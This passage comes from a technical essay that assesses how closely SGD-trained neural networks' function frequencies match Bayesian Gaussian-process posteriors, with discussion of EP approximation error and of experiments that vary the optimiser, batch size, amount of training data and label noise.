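For the fully connected network on MNIST, they took the constant from a sample of networks trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, because that sample had the highest raw sum. They used the same constant for the other experiments with that network. The LSTM and a fully connected network on a small dataset of radar readings from the ionosphere needed much larger corrections.

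| System | Multiplied by | Implied sum before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 3.59 | 28% |
| Fully connected network, ionosphere | 97 | 1% |
| LSTM, film reviews | $1.15 \times 10^5$ | 0.0009% |

Multiplying by a constant moves all the points on a logarithmic plot by the same distance. It can't change their order, bring scattered points closer to a line or alter the slope of that line. Any correlation between the EP estimates and the optimiser's frequencies is therefore the same before and after rescaling.

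Rescaling affects the claim that the two probabilities are about equal in size. A raw sum of 1% could mean that EP underestimates every probability a hundredfold, or that EP is accurate and 99% of the posterior lies on functions that training never found. In the second case, SGD and random sampling would give very different results. Setting the sum to 1 assumes that EP's error accounts for the whole shortfall. Mingard and colleagues reply that a large number of other high-probability functions would show up as a lack of correlation. That doesn't follow for the CE plots, because they leave out functions that the optimiser missed, and the probabilities of the remaining functions could still correlate.

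Their better evidence comes from MSE, where they could sample the posterior without EP. On MNIST, the functions that SGD also found account for 99.96% of the sampled MSE posterior, so it is fair to assume there that the sum is 1. That assumption is less secure for the systems with the largest corrections, where the functions that both methods found account for 43% of the sampled MSE posterior on the ionosphere data and 54% for the LSTM. Some of the missing probability must be due to small samples (the LSTM comparison had only 2,200 training runs), and the MSE and 0-1 posteriors may differ anyway.

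If we nevertheless take these shares at face value, rescaling to 1 inflates the estimates by a factor of about two. That is much smaller than 97 or 115,000, so EP probably accounts for most of the shortfall. For the LSTM, Mingard and colleagues also found that the MSE posterior's probabilities are of the same order of magnitude as the optimiser's. But the rescaled LSTM plot itself is not evidence that the absolute probabilities match.

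Multiplying by a constant also cannot correct an error that varies with the probability. Mingard and colleagues describe EP's error as a power law, and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* reports the same pattern. Suppose, for example, that EP's estimate is proportional to the true probability raised to the power 0.8. Two functions whose true probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000 would then appear to differ by a factor of about 1,600. A constant that corrected the estimate for the more probable function would leave the other estimate about six times too high. On a plot, this error would give the line the wrong slope, which readers could mistake for a difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

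In another check, Mingard and colleagues tested whether the estimated probabilities add up to 1. They used EP to estimate the average probability of functions at each level of error on MNIST, from none wrong to all wrong, and multiplied each average by the number of functions at that level. The products added up to about 0.1. They consider this encouraging because the probabilities span a huge range and a small random sample can easily miss the few most probable functions.

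### How accurate is EP for such problems?

Cunningham and colleagues tested EP on this kind of integral years before anyone used it to compare SGD with Bayesian sampling. They generated 1,000 random problems for each of several dimensions from 2 to 100 and compared EP with a slower but more accurate numerical method. When the region was a box with one constraint per dimension, EP's relative error in the logarithm of the probability was typically about 0.01% and rarely exceeded 1%. For regions with faces at arbitrary angles, the errors were usually ten to a hundred times larger.

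The error grows with the correlation between the outputs, even though an orthant is a well-behaved kind of box, with some sides at infinity. Stretching the space to make the bell curve round turns a box around highly correlated variables into a region with nearly parallel faces, which impose almost the same constraint several times.

Redundant constraints cause EP to underestimate the probability. Cunningham and colleagues demonstrated this by taking a square in two dimensions, for which EP is exact, and repeating its constraints up to 1,000 times. The region stayed the same, but the estimate fell further below the true probability as copies were added, because EP adds a separate Gaussian factor for each one. They also found that EP overestimates when a constraint taken alone lets in a lot of mass that the other constraints exclude, because EP counts some of that mass.

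A training set of 10,000 MNIST digits contains many redundant pairs, such as two nearly identical sevens labelled "odd", which impose nearly the same constraint. This fits the underestimation that Mingard and colleagues saw. In the two-point example, EP is also too low when the correlated outputs must have the same sign, and very slightly too high when they must have opposite signs.

Whether EP overestimates or underestimates probabilities is not settled, however. Mingard and colleagues say it underestimates them by a power law, citing Valle Pérez and colleagues, who wrote that it appeared to overestimate them. Valle Pérez and colleagues had compared EP's estimates with the frequencies of labellings of ten random MNIST images, which they measured by drawing random weights for a network with two hidden layers. The estimates correlated with the measured frequencies. For 1,000 images, the researchers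 could not measure frequencies directly, so they compared EP with the Laplace approximation, a cruder Gaussian method. The log probabilities from the two methods differed by less than about 10%.

If the natural logarithm of $P(S)$ were −500, a 10% error in it would change the probability by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The ratio of likelihoods is usable only because $P(f)$ and $P(S)$ share all the training constraints, so most of the error cancels. Even the LSTM's correction, a factor of $1.15 \times 10^5$, is small by this measure. Its natural logarithm is 11.7, so if the logarithm of $P(f)$ were −5,000, an uncancelled error of 0.25% would be enough to produce it.

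The independent tests do not extend to problems of this size. Cunningham and colleagues stopped at 100 dimensions and probabilities of about $10^{-9}$, while the MNIST calculation has 10,100 constraints. They showed that EP can still return a number for probabilities as small as $10^{-50000}$, but they couldn't check it because their reference method fails long before that. Running EP for longer doesn't remove the error, because it converges to an approximation rather than the true probability.

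Mingard and colleagues conclude that EP estimates relative probabilities reasonably well and absolute ones less well. Even the relative probabilities may be less reliable on harder tasks. On the network with seven binary inputs, where they could sample random weights directly, EP came close to the sampled probabilities for the simplest target rules but fell far short of them for more complex ones.

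## How closely did the two agree, and on which networks and datasets?

Valle Pérez and colleagues made the first function-by-function comparison in 2018, using the small network with seven binary inputs. They wanted to check an assumption behind their formula for predicting test error: that among the functions that fit the data, training produces each in roughly the same proportion as random weights would.

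### The seven-input network

The network had two hidden layers of 40 units. The researchers picked one list of 128 outputs at random for it to learn. The list's Lempel-Ziv complexity was 84, meaning a standard compression method needs about 12 different building blocks to encode it. Each training set gave the correct outputs for 118 of the 128 inputs, so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions fitted it. The researchers averaged both the optimiser's frequencies and the Gaussian process's probabilities over the training sets.

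Plain SGD could not fit the rule, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Adam and the SGD variant that more often picks the examples the network handles worst. They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The coefficient depended on the spread they assumed for the weights and biases.

| Gaussian-process setting | Correlation with SGD variant | Correlation with Adam |
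|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_w = \sigma_b = 10$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $\sigma_w = \sigma_b = 1$ | 0.72 | 0.66 |

These coefficients are based on few functions. The significance level the paper reports for each coefficient implies about 35 functions for the SGD variant and about 50 for Adam.

Averaging over training sets also builds in some correlation. The target rule fits every training set, but a function that differs from it at one input fits only the sets that omit that input, about 8% of them if the sets are random. The share is 0.55% for a function that differs at two inputs and 0.035% for three. Both averages contain this factor, so both fall steeply as functions differ from the target at more inputs, whatever the optimiser does. The factor can't explain all of the correlation, though, because it was the same at $\sigma_w = \sigma_b = 1$, where the correlation was much lower.

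It is hard to say which setting is the fair one. In the same paper's image experiments, the variance of the SGD-trained networks' weights was about a tenth of what Valle Pérez and colleagues had assumed. Putting the measured variance into their formula made its predictions of test error much worse. They thought this might mean that SGD favours better solutions than random sampling does, and they called the comparison promising but said it needed much more work.

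The low correlations in 2018 may have come from approximations in the Gaussian-process calculation rather than from a real difference between training and random sampling. When Mingard and colleagues later sampled the small network's weights directly, with $\sigma_w = \sigma_b = 1$, the posterior probabilities correlated with SGD's frequencies and were of a similar order of magnitude for all seven target rules they tried. These rules were simpler than the 2018 one, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

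### A million networks trained on MNIST

The main experiment, with the fully connected network on MNIST, avoids most of these problems. It uses plain SGD and MSE loss, so it doesn't need EP, and SGD's initialisation sets the spread of the weights. Mingard and colleagues compared a million trained networks with a million draws from the Gaussian-process posterior.

They present the result as a scatter plot in which each dot is one function. The horizontal axis shows the share of SGD runs that ended at the function, and the vertical axis shows its share of the Gaussian-process draws, both on logarithmic scales. A dot at $10^{-3}$ across and $10^{-4}$ up, for example, would be a function that SGD found about 1,000 times and the Gaussian process about 100 times. A dashed diagonal marks equal frequencies, so this dot would lie a factor of ten below it. Each dot's colour shows how many images the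 function misclassifies. The functions to the right of a dotted vertical line together account for 90% of the SGD runs.

Most dots lie within a factor of ten of the diagonal, over a range of about five powers of ten. The two samples share 913 functions, which account for nearly all the probability in both.

| | SGD | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of samples on the 913 common functions | 97.70% | 99.96% |
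| Average error on the 100 images | 1.88% | 1.61% |

The same few tens of functions make up 90% of the probability for both SGD and the Gaussian process. Mingard (2025) revisits the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, and adds that a single function with one error makes up about half of each distribution.

Accuracy alone would produce some overlap, because only 166,751 of the possible labellings have three errors or fewer, and any two good classifiers will mostly produce labellings from that set. But accuracy doesn't explain why the runs are so concentrated. If every image were equally easy to misclassify, all 166,751 labellings together would account for only 88% of the SGD runs. In the experiment, a few tens of labellings account for more than that. SGD and random sampling therefore agree on much more than the number of images classified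 correctly.

The differences between the two distributions are too large to be sampling noise. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the Gaussian-process draws, while only about 400 of the draws landed on functions that SGD never found. Since the two samples are the same size, these numbers would be similar if the distributions were the same. Mingard also observes in the thesis that all the dots for functions SGD rarely finds lie below the plot's diagonal, and concludes that the two distributions are strongly correlated but cannot be equal.

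SGD also does slightly worse on average, getting 1.88 images wrong against 1.61 for the Gaussian-process posterior. With a million samples of each, the gap is too large to be due to chance. If SGD were especially good at finding functions that generalise, we would expect it to make fewer errors than the posterior.

In another MNIST run with a million trained networks, SGD had a lower error than the Gaussian process, 2.64% against 3.22%, reversing the earlier order. Mingard and colleagues used 50 test images for this run and batches of 128 instead of 32. They attribute the higher error rates to one hard-to-classify image in the smaller test set. Because the batch size also changed, the two runs don't show whether the choice of images or the training settings caused the reversal. The reversal does show that a difference of this size is weak evidence of which method generalises better overall.

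### What the 913 functions have in common

The function that has half the probability in each distribution misclassifies only one of the 100 images. If errors on different images are independent, almost every network must misclassify that image for the function to be so common. The Gaussian process makes 1.61 errors on average. If one of them is nearly always on that image, the other 99 images account for about 0.6 errors in total, so a network classifies all 99 correctly a little more than half the time.

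Mingard and colleagues tested whether the errors really are independent. They measured the share $p_i$ of networks that misread each image $i$, and used these shares to predict how often each function should occur:

$$P(f) \approx \prod_{i\ \text{right}} (1-p_i) \prod_{i\ \text{wrong}} p_i$$

The predictions came close to the measured frequencies for both SGD and the Gaussian process. The shares vary by many orders of magnitude between images, so a few hard images account for most of the errors.

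If the formula holds, the frequencies of all 913 functions follow from at most 100 error rates, and only the rates for the harder images matter much. The 913 dots are therefore not separate confirmations. Most of the agreement arises because SGD and the Gaussian process have high error rates on the same images, and those rates are similar. When Mingard and colleagues plotted the two sets of error rates against each other, they found a fairly tight correlation for the hardest images.

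The formula may also explain why the rare functions stray from the diagonal. Each further error multiplies a function's probability by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, the odds of misclassifying that image. Suppose these odds are 1.5 times as high for SGD as for the Gaussian process on several moderately hard images. Relative to the function that gets them all right, a function that gets one wrong would then be about 1.5 times as frequent under SGD as under the Gaussian process, and a function that gets four wrong would be about five times as frequent. Small differences on single images would therefore hardly affect the common functions but would compound for the rare ones, as in the plot.

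Results on the second MNIST test set, which Mingard and colleagues compared with the first using Adam and CE loss, support this reading. The overall relation between training and the posterior is similar on both sets, but on the second the function with no errors is considerably more probable and the most probable function with one error is less probable. The second set probably lacks an image as hard as the one that dominates the first. The choice of the 100 images affects which function is most probable, but does not seem to affect the correlation between a function's probability under training and under the posterior.

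### Probabilities from no errors to a hundred

The scatter plot covers only functions that appeared in a million samples, and nearly all of those are accurate. For other functions, Mingard and colleagues used EP estimates at each level of error. They made 20 functions per level by randomly flipping a set number of the correct labels.

The average logarithm of the probability falls almost in a straight line as the errors increase, so each additional error divides the typical probability by about the same factor. Over the whole range, the probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude. Accurate functions dominate the posterior because this decline is steep enough to outweigh the much larger number of inaccurate functions. There are about $10^{29}$ labellings with exactly 50 errors, and if a typical one had a probability of even $10^{-29}$, together they would take up all the probability.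 Independent errors would produce such a curve, because flipping a randomly chosen label usually means getting an easy image wrong, which is very improbable each time.

The estimates behind the curve are rough, since they imply a total probability of about 0.1 instead of 1, but an error of a factor of ten matters little for a curve that spans hundreds of orders of magnitude. Much of the shortfall probably arises because one function dominates and random sampling often misses it. In the MSE experiment, one of the 100 functions with a single error holds about half the probability, and a random sample of 20 has only a one-in-five chance of including it. At two errors, only 99 of the 4,950 functions get the hardest image wrong, and a sample of 20 will usually contain none of them. EP's tendency to underestimate probabilities may account for some of the rest.

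Mingard and colleagues also checked whether less probable functions are more complex. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of test images for which a small change to the pixels can change the label. Among 500 functions with different numbers of errors, those with a higher ratio had more errors and a lower posterior probability. They had to train a network to reproduce each function before measuring its ratio, so the values partly reflect how training leads the network to label inputs between the images.

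None of this tests SGD on inaccurate functions, which are far too improbable to appear in training. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall exponentially as accuracy drops, as the Gaussian process's do, but they can compare the two methods only on accurate functions.

### Clothing, film reviews and radar readings

The remaining comparisons vary the network and the data. The ionosphere network has three hidden layers of 256 units and learns to classify radar readings from 301 examples, each described by 34 numbers. The CE experiments have no overlap figures, because the researchers ran EP only on functions that training had found.

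| System | Optimiser and loss | Training runs / posterior draws | Average error, trained / posterior | Share on common functions, trained / posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Adam, CE | – / EP | 2.11% / – | – |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Adam, CE | – / EP | 2.25% / – | – |
| Convolutional with pooling, Fashion-MNIST | Adam, CE | – / EP | 1.96% / – | – |
| The same with batch normalisation | Adam, CE | – / EP | 2.11% / – | – |
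| Convolutional with pooling, Fashion-MNIST | SGD, MSE | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2.01% / 2.00% | One function over 99% in both |
| LSTM, film reviews | Adam, CE | 10,000 / EP | 4.28% / – | – |
| LSTM, film reviews | Adadelta, MSE | 2,200 / 26,000 | 5.22% / 5.04% | 77.0% / 54.1% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | Adam, MSE | – / – | 4.59% / 5.41% | 99.8% / 43.1% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | Adam, CE | – / EP | 5.88% / – | – |

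A dash means Mingard and colleagues list no figure for that system. The film-review and ionosphere experiments use 50 test inputs, and the Fashion-MNIST experiments use 100. Adadelta is another variant of SGD.

The convolutional network trained with MSE loss has the closest match in the table, but it has limited value as evidence. SGD and the Gaussian process both find the same function more than 99% of the time. Both average almost exactly two errors, so this function must get two of the 100 pictures wrong. With 4,950 possible pairs of pictures, getting the same pair wrong is real agreement, although both may be pictures that most classifiers would get wrong. Fewer than 20 of the 2,000 training runs ended at any other function, so at most one other function can have reached the cut-off of ten. The experiment therefore can't show whether SGD and the posterior rank the less probable functions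 in the same order.

The Fashion-MNIST experiments with CE loss cover more functions, and they also test whether the posterior tracks a change of architecture. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, to the convolutional network. This lowered the average error from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most probable function with one error became more probable under Adam, and its posterior probability rose too. The posterior calculation, which involves no training, therefore correctly predicted the direction in which the new architecture would move the trained networks, and a correlation within a single system can't provide that kind of evidence.

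In these CE experiments the dots do not follow the diagonal as closely as they do for MSE loss. For the convolutional network with pooling, the thesis notes that Adam favours the high-probability functions even more strongly than the posterior does. Mingard describes the general pattern in the small-scale experiments with the formula

$$\log P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S) \approx a \log P_B(f|S) + \text{constant}$$

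where $a$ is close to 1 and usually not below it. If $a$ were 1.2, for example, a function with 100 times the posterior probability of another would come up about 250 times as often in training.

Mingard and colleagues suspect that EP causes the tilt, while the thesis treats it as a property of the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues have some evidence for their view. When they trained the MNIST network with MSE loss and with CE loss, the two sets of frequencies scattered around the diagonal, so the choice of loss made little systematic difference to SGD. But when they compared the MSE posterior with EP's estimate of the CE posterior, the estimate was too low overall and its line was not steep enough. An experiment with MSE loss could separate the two explanations, because it doesn't need EP, but the one on Fashion-MNIST produced only a single dominant function. In the main MNIST experiment,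 which doesn't use EP, the tilt goes the other way, and SGD finds the rare functions more often than the posterior predicts. That makes it harder to believe that optimisers in general favour probable functions more strongly than the posterior predicts.

For the film reviews, 2,200 training runs are too few to expect a high overlap on a task with this many errors. Suppose the two distributions were identical and each review had an independent 5% chance of being misjudged. Samples of 2,200 and 26,000 would then share functions holding about 60% of the trained networks' probability and 38% of the posterior's. The measured overlaps are higher, as expected when some reviews are harder than others. The posterior's overlap is also the lower of the two, which makes sense because the smaller sample misses more of what the larger one finds.

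So the low overlap isn't evidence of disagreement, but it isn't strong evidence of agreement either, because samples this small could hide a substantial difference. The larger film-review experiment, with 10,000 runs and CE loss, also shows a correlation, which Mingard and colleagues call reasonable. But its EP estimates needed such heavy rescaling that the experiment can only test whether the two methods rank the functions similarly.

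The ionosphere result is harder to explain by small samples alone. In 99.8% of its runs, Adam found functions that the Gaussian process also found, but 57% of the posterior probability lies on functions that Adam never reached. This could be because there were far fewer training runs than posterior draws, or because Adam concentrates on fewer functions than the posterior does. The average errors fit the second explanation, since Adam gets 4.59% of the readings wrong and the Gaussian process 5.41%. The 301 training examples also rule out fewer functions, and Mingard and colleagues find that the posterior favours accurate functions less strongly here than on either set of images. They describe the correlation as fairly good, and it is consistent with the MNIST result but adds little to it.

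The case for close agreement depends mainly on the fully connected network trained on MNIST, where the comparison uses a million samples each from SGD and the Gaussian process, without EP. The pooling result adds some support from a different architecture. The results on film reviews and radar readings show that the correlation extends beyond images, but they can't establish how close it is.

All of these are fairly easy tasks, with errors of at most 6%. Mingard also compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a convolutional network with pooling. The trained networks and the matching Gaussian process had similar overall accuracies, 85.3% and 83.9%. (The thesis labels these figures as errors, but they only make sense as accuracies.) Function frequencies were clearly less correlated than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The two methods had made errors on largely the same MNIST images,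 but on CIFAR-10 they got different photographs right. For two of the test photographs, the Gaussian process gave the wrong label about 75% of the time and the trained networks only about 5% of the time.

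## What weakens the agreement?

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in several ways, so it is hard to tell what weakened the correlation on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues kept the same fully connected network and changed one thing at a time: the batch size, the learning rate (a multiplier on the size of every step), the optimiser, the length of training, the number of training examples or the quality of the labels.

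The posterior calculation does not use batch size, learning rate, optimiser or training length. For a given loss, each function has the same $P_B(f|S)$ however the networks are trained, so any real change in the counts must come from the training. This holds even where the EP estimate of a probability is wrong, because the error is the same in every comparison. But more data or worse labels change the posterior as well as the training.

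### Batch size and learning rate

With Adam and CE loss, larger batches gave worse networks. The steps per epoch in this table follow from the 10,000 training images.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Steps per epoch | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 313 | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 79 | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 20 | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 20 | 2.14% |

Chance can't explain these gaps, because even with only 10,000 runs per setting, random variation in the average error would be below 0.02 percentage points. A single posterior can't equal several distributions with such different errors, so $P_{\text{OPT}}$ and $P_B$ cannot be exactly equal in general. The size and importance of the differences are still open questions.

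Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that small batches generalise better at a fixed learning rate. Other groups later found that a higher learning rate can make up for a larger batch. The last row of the table fits the later finding. An epoch with batches of 512 has about a quarter as many steps as one with batches of 128, so steps four times as long move the weights roughly as far.

Comparing errors alone can hide differences in how often SGD finds each function. Mingard and colleagues plotted the function frequencies for batch size 128 against those for 512. Over the whole range of functions, the frequencies agreed more closely when the learning rate was the same, even though the errors differed. Quadrupling the learning rate brought only the frequencies of the most common functions closer together. Those functions dominate the average error, so the errors became nearly equal even though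 the frequencies of rarer functions moved further apart.

With MSE loss, the trend reversed. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 improved generalisation, because Adam then found a few probable, accurate functions more often. A common explanation for the benefit of small batches is that their noisier steps push SGD towards better solutions. That explanation must be incomplete if changing the loss function is enough to reverse the effect.

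### Optimisers and overtraining

Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop adjust the step size separately for each weight, based on that weight's past gradients. Mingard and colleagues compared them at batch size 128 with cross-entropy loss, first stopping at zero training error and then with overtraining.

| Optimiser | Stopped at zero training error | Overtrained |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
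| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The posterior correlates well with all four optimisers, but they fall into two pairs. Adam finds functions at much the same rates as Adagrad, and RMSprop at much the same rates as Adadelta, while the rates differ noticeably between the pairs. An approximation error can't have produced this difference, because these comparisons compare the optimisers' counts directly, without a Gaussian process or EP.

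The pairs don't seem to reflect fixed properties of the algorithms, though. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembles RMSprop with batches of 128, so changing the batch size can move an optimiser from one pair to the other. The optimisers also used a software library's default settings, so some of the spread may come from how well each default suits this task. Mingard and colleagues warn against concluding that RMSprop is better in general.

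Overtraining helped Adagrad and Adam most and hardly changed RMSprop, which narrowed the spread in error from 2.6-fold to 2.2-fold. Some of the difference between optimisers therefore depends on when training stops. Overtraining also clearly reduced the scatter in the plots against the posterior, across the whole range of probabilities. Mingard and colleagues suggest that longer training lets an optimiser get closer to its long-run average behaviour. That seems plausible to me, because a run that stops at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy has only just entered the region of weights that fit S, whereas the posterior covers the whole region.

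They argued that the 0-1 likelihood best describes an optimiser that stops as soon as it fits S. But the match improved when training continued past that point, which slightly weakens the case for their choice of posterior.

### More training data

Mingard and colleagues also trained the network with Adam and CE loss on training sets of four sizes.

| Training examples | Average error |
|---|---|
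| 1,000 | 6.65% |
| 5,000 | 3.33% |
| 10,000 | 2.20% |
| 20,000 | 0.89% |

As the training set grew, the most probable functions became several orders of magnitude more probable, both in training and under the posterior. Fewer functions accounted for 90% of the runs, and the correlation tightened considerably.

More training data has at least two effects. It rules out more functions, so both distributions concentrate on the accurate ones that remain. It also makes the counts more reliable, because the same number of runs is spread over fewer functions. Some of the scatter at 1,000 examples is therefore sampling noise, but the plots can't show how much.

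The same problem affects the most striking figure from the small training sets. With MSE loss, Adagrad and 1,000 examples, the functions that turned up in the Gaussian-process sample held only about 40% of Adagrad's probability. That may be no lower than one should expect from two identical distributions. If all 100 images were equally hard, with an error rate like Adam's 6.65%, two samples of a million from the same distribution would share functions holding only about 6% of the probability, because most runs would end at functions too rare to appear twice. Real images are not equally hard, which raises the expected overlap above 6%.

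### Wrong labels

Label noise weakened the agreement most clearly. Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels and trained the network with MSE loss until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. They then compared the network with the Gaussian process on 50 test images. The control was the clean-label run that also used 50 test images and batches of 128.

| | Clean labels | 20% randomised |
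|---|---|---|
| Average error, SGD | 2.64% | 13.4% |
| Average error, Gaussian process | 3.22% | 5.80% |
| SGD's probability on shared functions | – | 24.3% |
| Gaussian process's probability on shared functions | – | 99.3% |

SGD's error rose fivefold, while the Gaussian process's nearly doubled. SGD still found almost all the functions that are likely under the Gaussian process, but three quarters of its runs ended on functions that never appeared among the Gaussian-process draws.

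The 24.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as the 40% above. At an error of 13.4%, SGD's runs find so many different functions that a second sample of 100,000 networks would miss most of them too. The gap between the average errors, 5.80% and 13.4%, is much harder to dismiss because sampling noise can't explain it.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to a weaker bias in the posterior. They used EP and the 0-1 likelihood to calculate how the typical probability of a function falls as its errors increase, and found that it falls less steeply when more labels are random. With 20% or 50% of the labels randomised, the fall is too shallow to outweigh the huge number of less accurate functions, so these should dominate the posterior. They expect SGD to follow the posterior only where it makes some functions much more probable than others. Where the differences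 are small, other features of the training can determine which function a run finds.

*Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, argues that where data contain little signal, the optimiser determines which of many nearly equivalent functions a network learns, even when the test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

But a weaker bias doesn't fit the Gaussian process results very well. If a huge number of inaccurate functions had dominated its posterior, its error would have risen much further than 5.80%, and 100,000 SGD runs could not have found functions holding 99.3% of its probability. The posterior in this experiment was still highly concentrated, and it differed from the one behind the flatter curves because the sampling used MSE.

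The MSE calculation allows for noise in the labels, with a variance of 0.002, so the Gaussian process doesn't have to fit every label. Suppose that the other 9,999 training images predict an output with mean $m$ and variance $v$ for a given image, and that its label is $y$. Including the label changes the mean to

$$\frac{0.002\,m + v\,y}{0.002 + v}$$

If the other images strongly indicate +1 but the label is wrongly −1, the prediction depends on $v$. With $v = 0.004$, the mean is −0.33, so the process predicts the wrong label. With $v = 0.001$, the mean is +0.33, so it treats the label as noise and predicts +1.

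A noise variance of 0.002 is small compared with labels of ±1, but not with this network's outputs, which have a typical prior variance of only about 0.04 under the kernel formulas when pixels lie between 0 and 1. The Gaussian process therefore doesn't fit a wrong label when conditioning on the other images removes more than about 95% of that variance, which seems possible for a digit with many very similar images in the training set. An SGD run, however, counted only once it had reproduced every wrong label. Mingard and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong labels the Gaussian process fitted.

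Separate experiments show how much this freedom can matter. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained a network on increasingly large samples of two-class MNIST with some labels flipped, and measured its error on clean test labels. After one epoch, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, its error approached zero as the training set grew. The same architecture trained to a perfect fit still had substantial error however much data it was given. Across their classification experiments with perfectly fitted networks, the test error rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels.

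SGD's result is close to what this pattern predicts. If randomising a label means drawing a new one at random, about half of the randomised labels stay correct by chance, so roughly 10% of the training labels were wrong. Adding ten points to the clean error of 2.64% gives nearly 13%, compared with the measured 13.4%. SGD's error is then the usual result of memorising wrong labels, and the Gaussian process's small increase in error needs explaining.

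The noise variance may not fully explain the gap. Mallinar and colleagues prove, under some approximations, that the effect of label noise on kernel regression with a fixed noise term disappears as data accumulate. But they also find that without the term, label noise usually adds less than an equal amount of error. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) reports that kernel classifiers that fit noisy MNIST labels exactly still come close to the best achievable error. Removing the noise term might therefore leave much of the gap, which would then reflect a real difference between trained networks and the Gaussian process.

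Theory doesn't settle which it is. Madhow and Wang extend their theorem on randomly drawn weights to regression with corrupted labels, but their bound on the error no longer shrinks to zero as data accumulate and instead levels off at a value proportional to the share of corrupted labels. This suggests that random sampling would also have higher error if it had to fit every wrong label, but an upper bound can't show this. A direct test would repeat the experiment with a much smaller noise variance and check that the Gaussian process reproduces the wrong labels.

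### How small is a second-order effect?

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior determines SGD's behaviour "to first order", with "second order" deviations that depend on the training settings. They tie this to the questions of why overparameterised networks generalise at all and how to make a network that already generalises do better. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, call these the first-order and second-order questions and note that people sometimes conflate them.

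The distinction helps with the question of why networks generalise at all. Guessing gets 50% of the digits wrong, while the worst optimiser gets 2.63% wrong with clean labels and 10,000 examples. Neither Adagrad nor RMSprop needs a special property of its own to avoid the vast majority of functions that fit S, whatever the difference between them.

The remaining differences between optimisers are small on the scale of the plots, but they matter to someone using the network. If all images were equally hard, the fully correct labelling would come up in 36% of RMSprop's runs and 7% of Adagrad's. This fivefold difference is less than one order of magnitude, while the plots cover several and the posterior varies over hundreds. But Adagrad makes 2.6 times as many mistakes as RMSprop. With 10,000 training examples, switching from Adam to RMSprop lowers the error to 1.02%, almost as much as doubling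 the training set does.

These comparisons rest on 100 test images, and a few hard ones cause most of the errors. A single image that networks trained with one optimiser nearly always misclassify, and those trained with another nearly always get right, would account for about one percentage point of the difference in error rates. The 2.6-fold spread is real for this test set but could be quite different on another.

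The small network with seven binary inputs is a cleaner example because Mingard and colleagues could sample its weights directly. With CE loss, SGD found the most probable functions about twice as often as random sampling did. They note that even a twofold difference can change the average error significantly when one function dominates. If that function's share rose from 40% to 80%, for instance, the share left for all other functions would fall from 60% to 20%.

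Later work by some of the same researchers shows how misleading a logarithmic scale can be. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. They drew the initial weights from a wider distribution than usual, which weakened the network's prior preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but the network generalised much worse on simple target rules than one with the usual spread of weights.

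The reason is that there are so many complex functions. Suppose about $2^K$ functions take $K$ bits to describe, and each has prior probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$. If $a = 1$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If $a = 0.8$, a function 100 bits simpler than another is $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, times as probable. But there are $2^{100}$ times as many functions at the more complex level, so together they are about a million times as probable as all those at the simpler level.

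This experiment supports the case for the prior, since training could not make up for the weaker preference. It also shows that two distributions can both very strongly favour simple functions yet generalise very differently. A modest difference in slope between SGD and the posterior could therefore have a large effect on generalisation. The CE plots can't rule out such a difference, because EP also distorts the slope.

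Other researchers doubt that the optimiser's influence is secondary. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that an optimiser affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns, and that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, much as they design architectures. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) offers evidence from six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations, where a simple but unreliable cue is enough to fit the training data. Networks trained with SGD tended to rely on the simple cue, while those trained with Adam learned a richer set of features and did better on the test measures.

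The MNIST comparisons could easily miss an effect like this because their test images come from the same source as the training images. A cue that works on S will usually work on E too, so networks that rely on different cues can produce the same string of labels.

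## Why would gradient descent land near the Bayesian posterior at all?

Gradient descent follows the slope of the error downhill, whereas the posterior describes random draws of weights. Mingard and colleagues write that they would not expect the two to agree for an arbitrary learner. They describe their arguments for neural networks as heuristic, and exact results exist only for simpler models.

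### Large regions and large basins

The training error forms a landscape over the space of weights, and each function that fits S occupies a region at the bottom. The region's volume determines the function's posterior probability, and its basin of attraction determines how likely SGD is to find that function. Mingard and colleagues argue that if some regions are many orders of magnitude larger than others, the sizes of their basins should roughly track their volumes. They cite a similar 2017 argument by Wu and colleagues, who estimated volumes from the flatness of the landscape around a solution. That flatness tracked generalisation for plain gradient descent as well as for SGD.

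To see what the argument assumes, write

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S) = c_f \, P_B(f|S)$$

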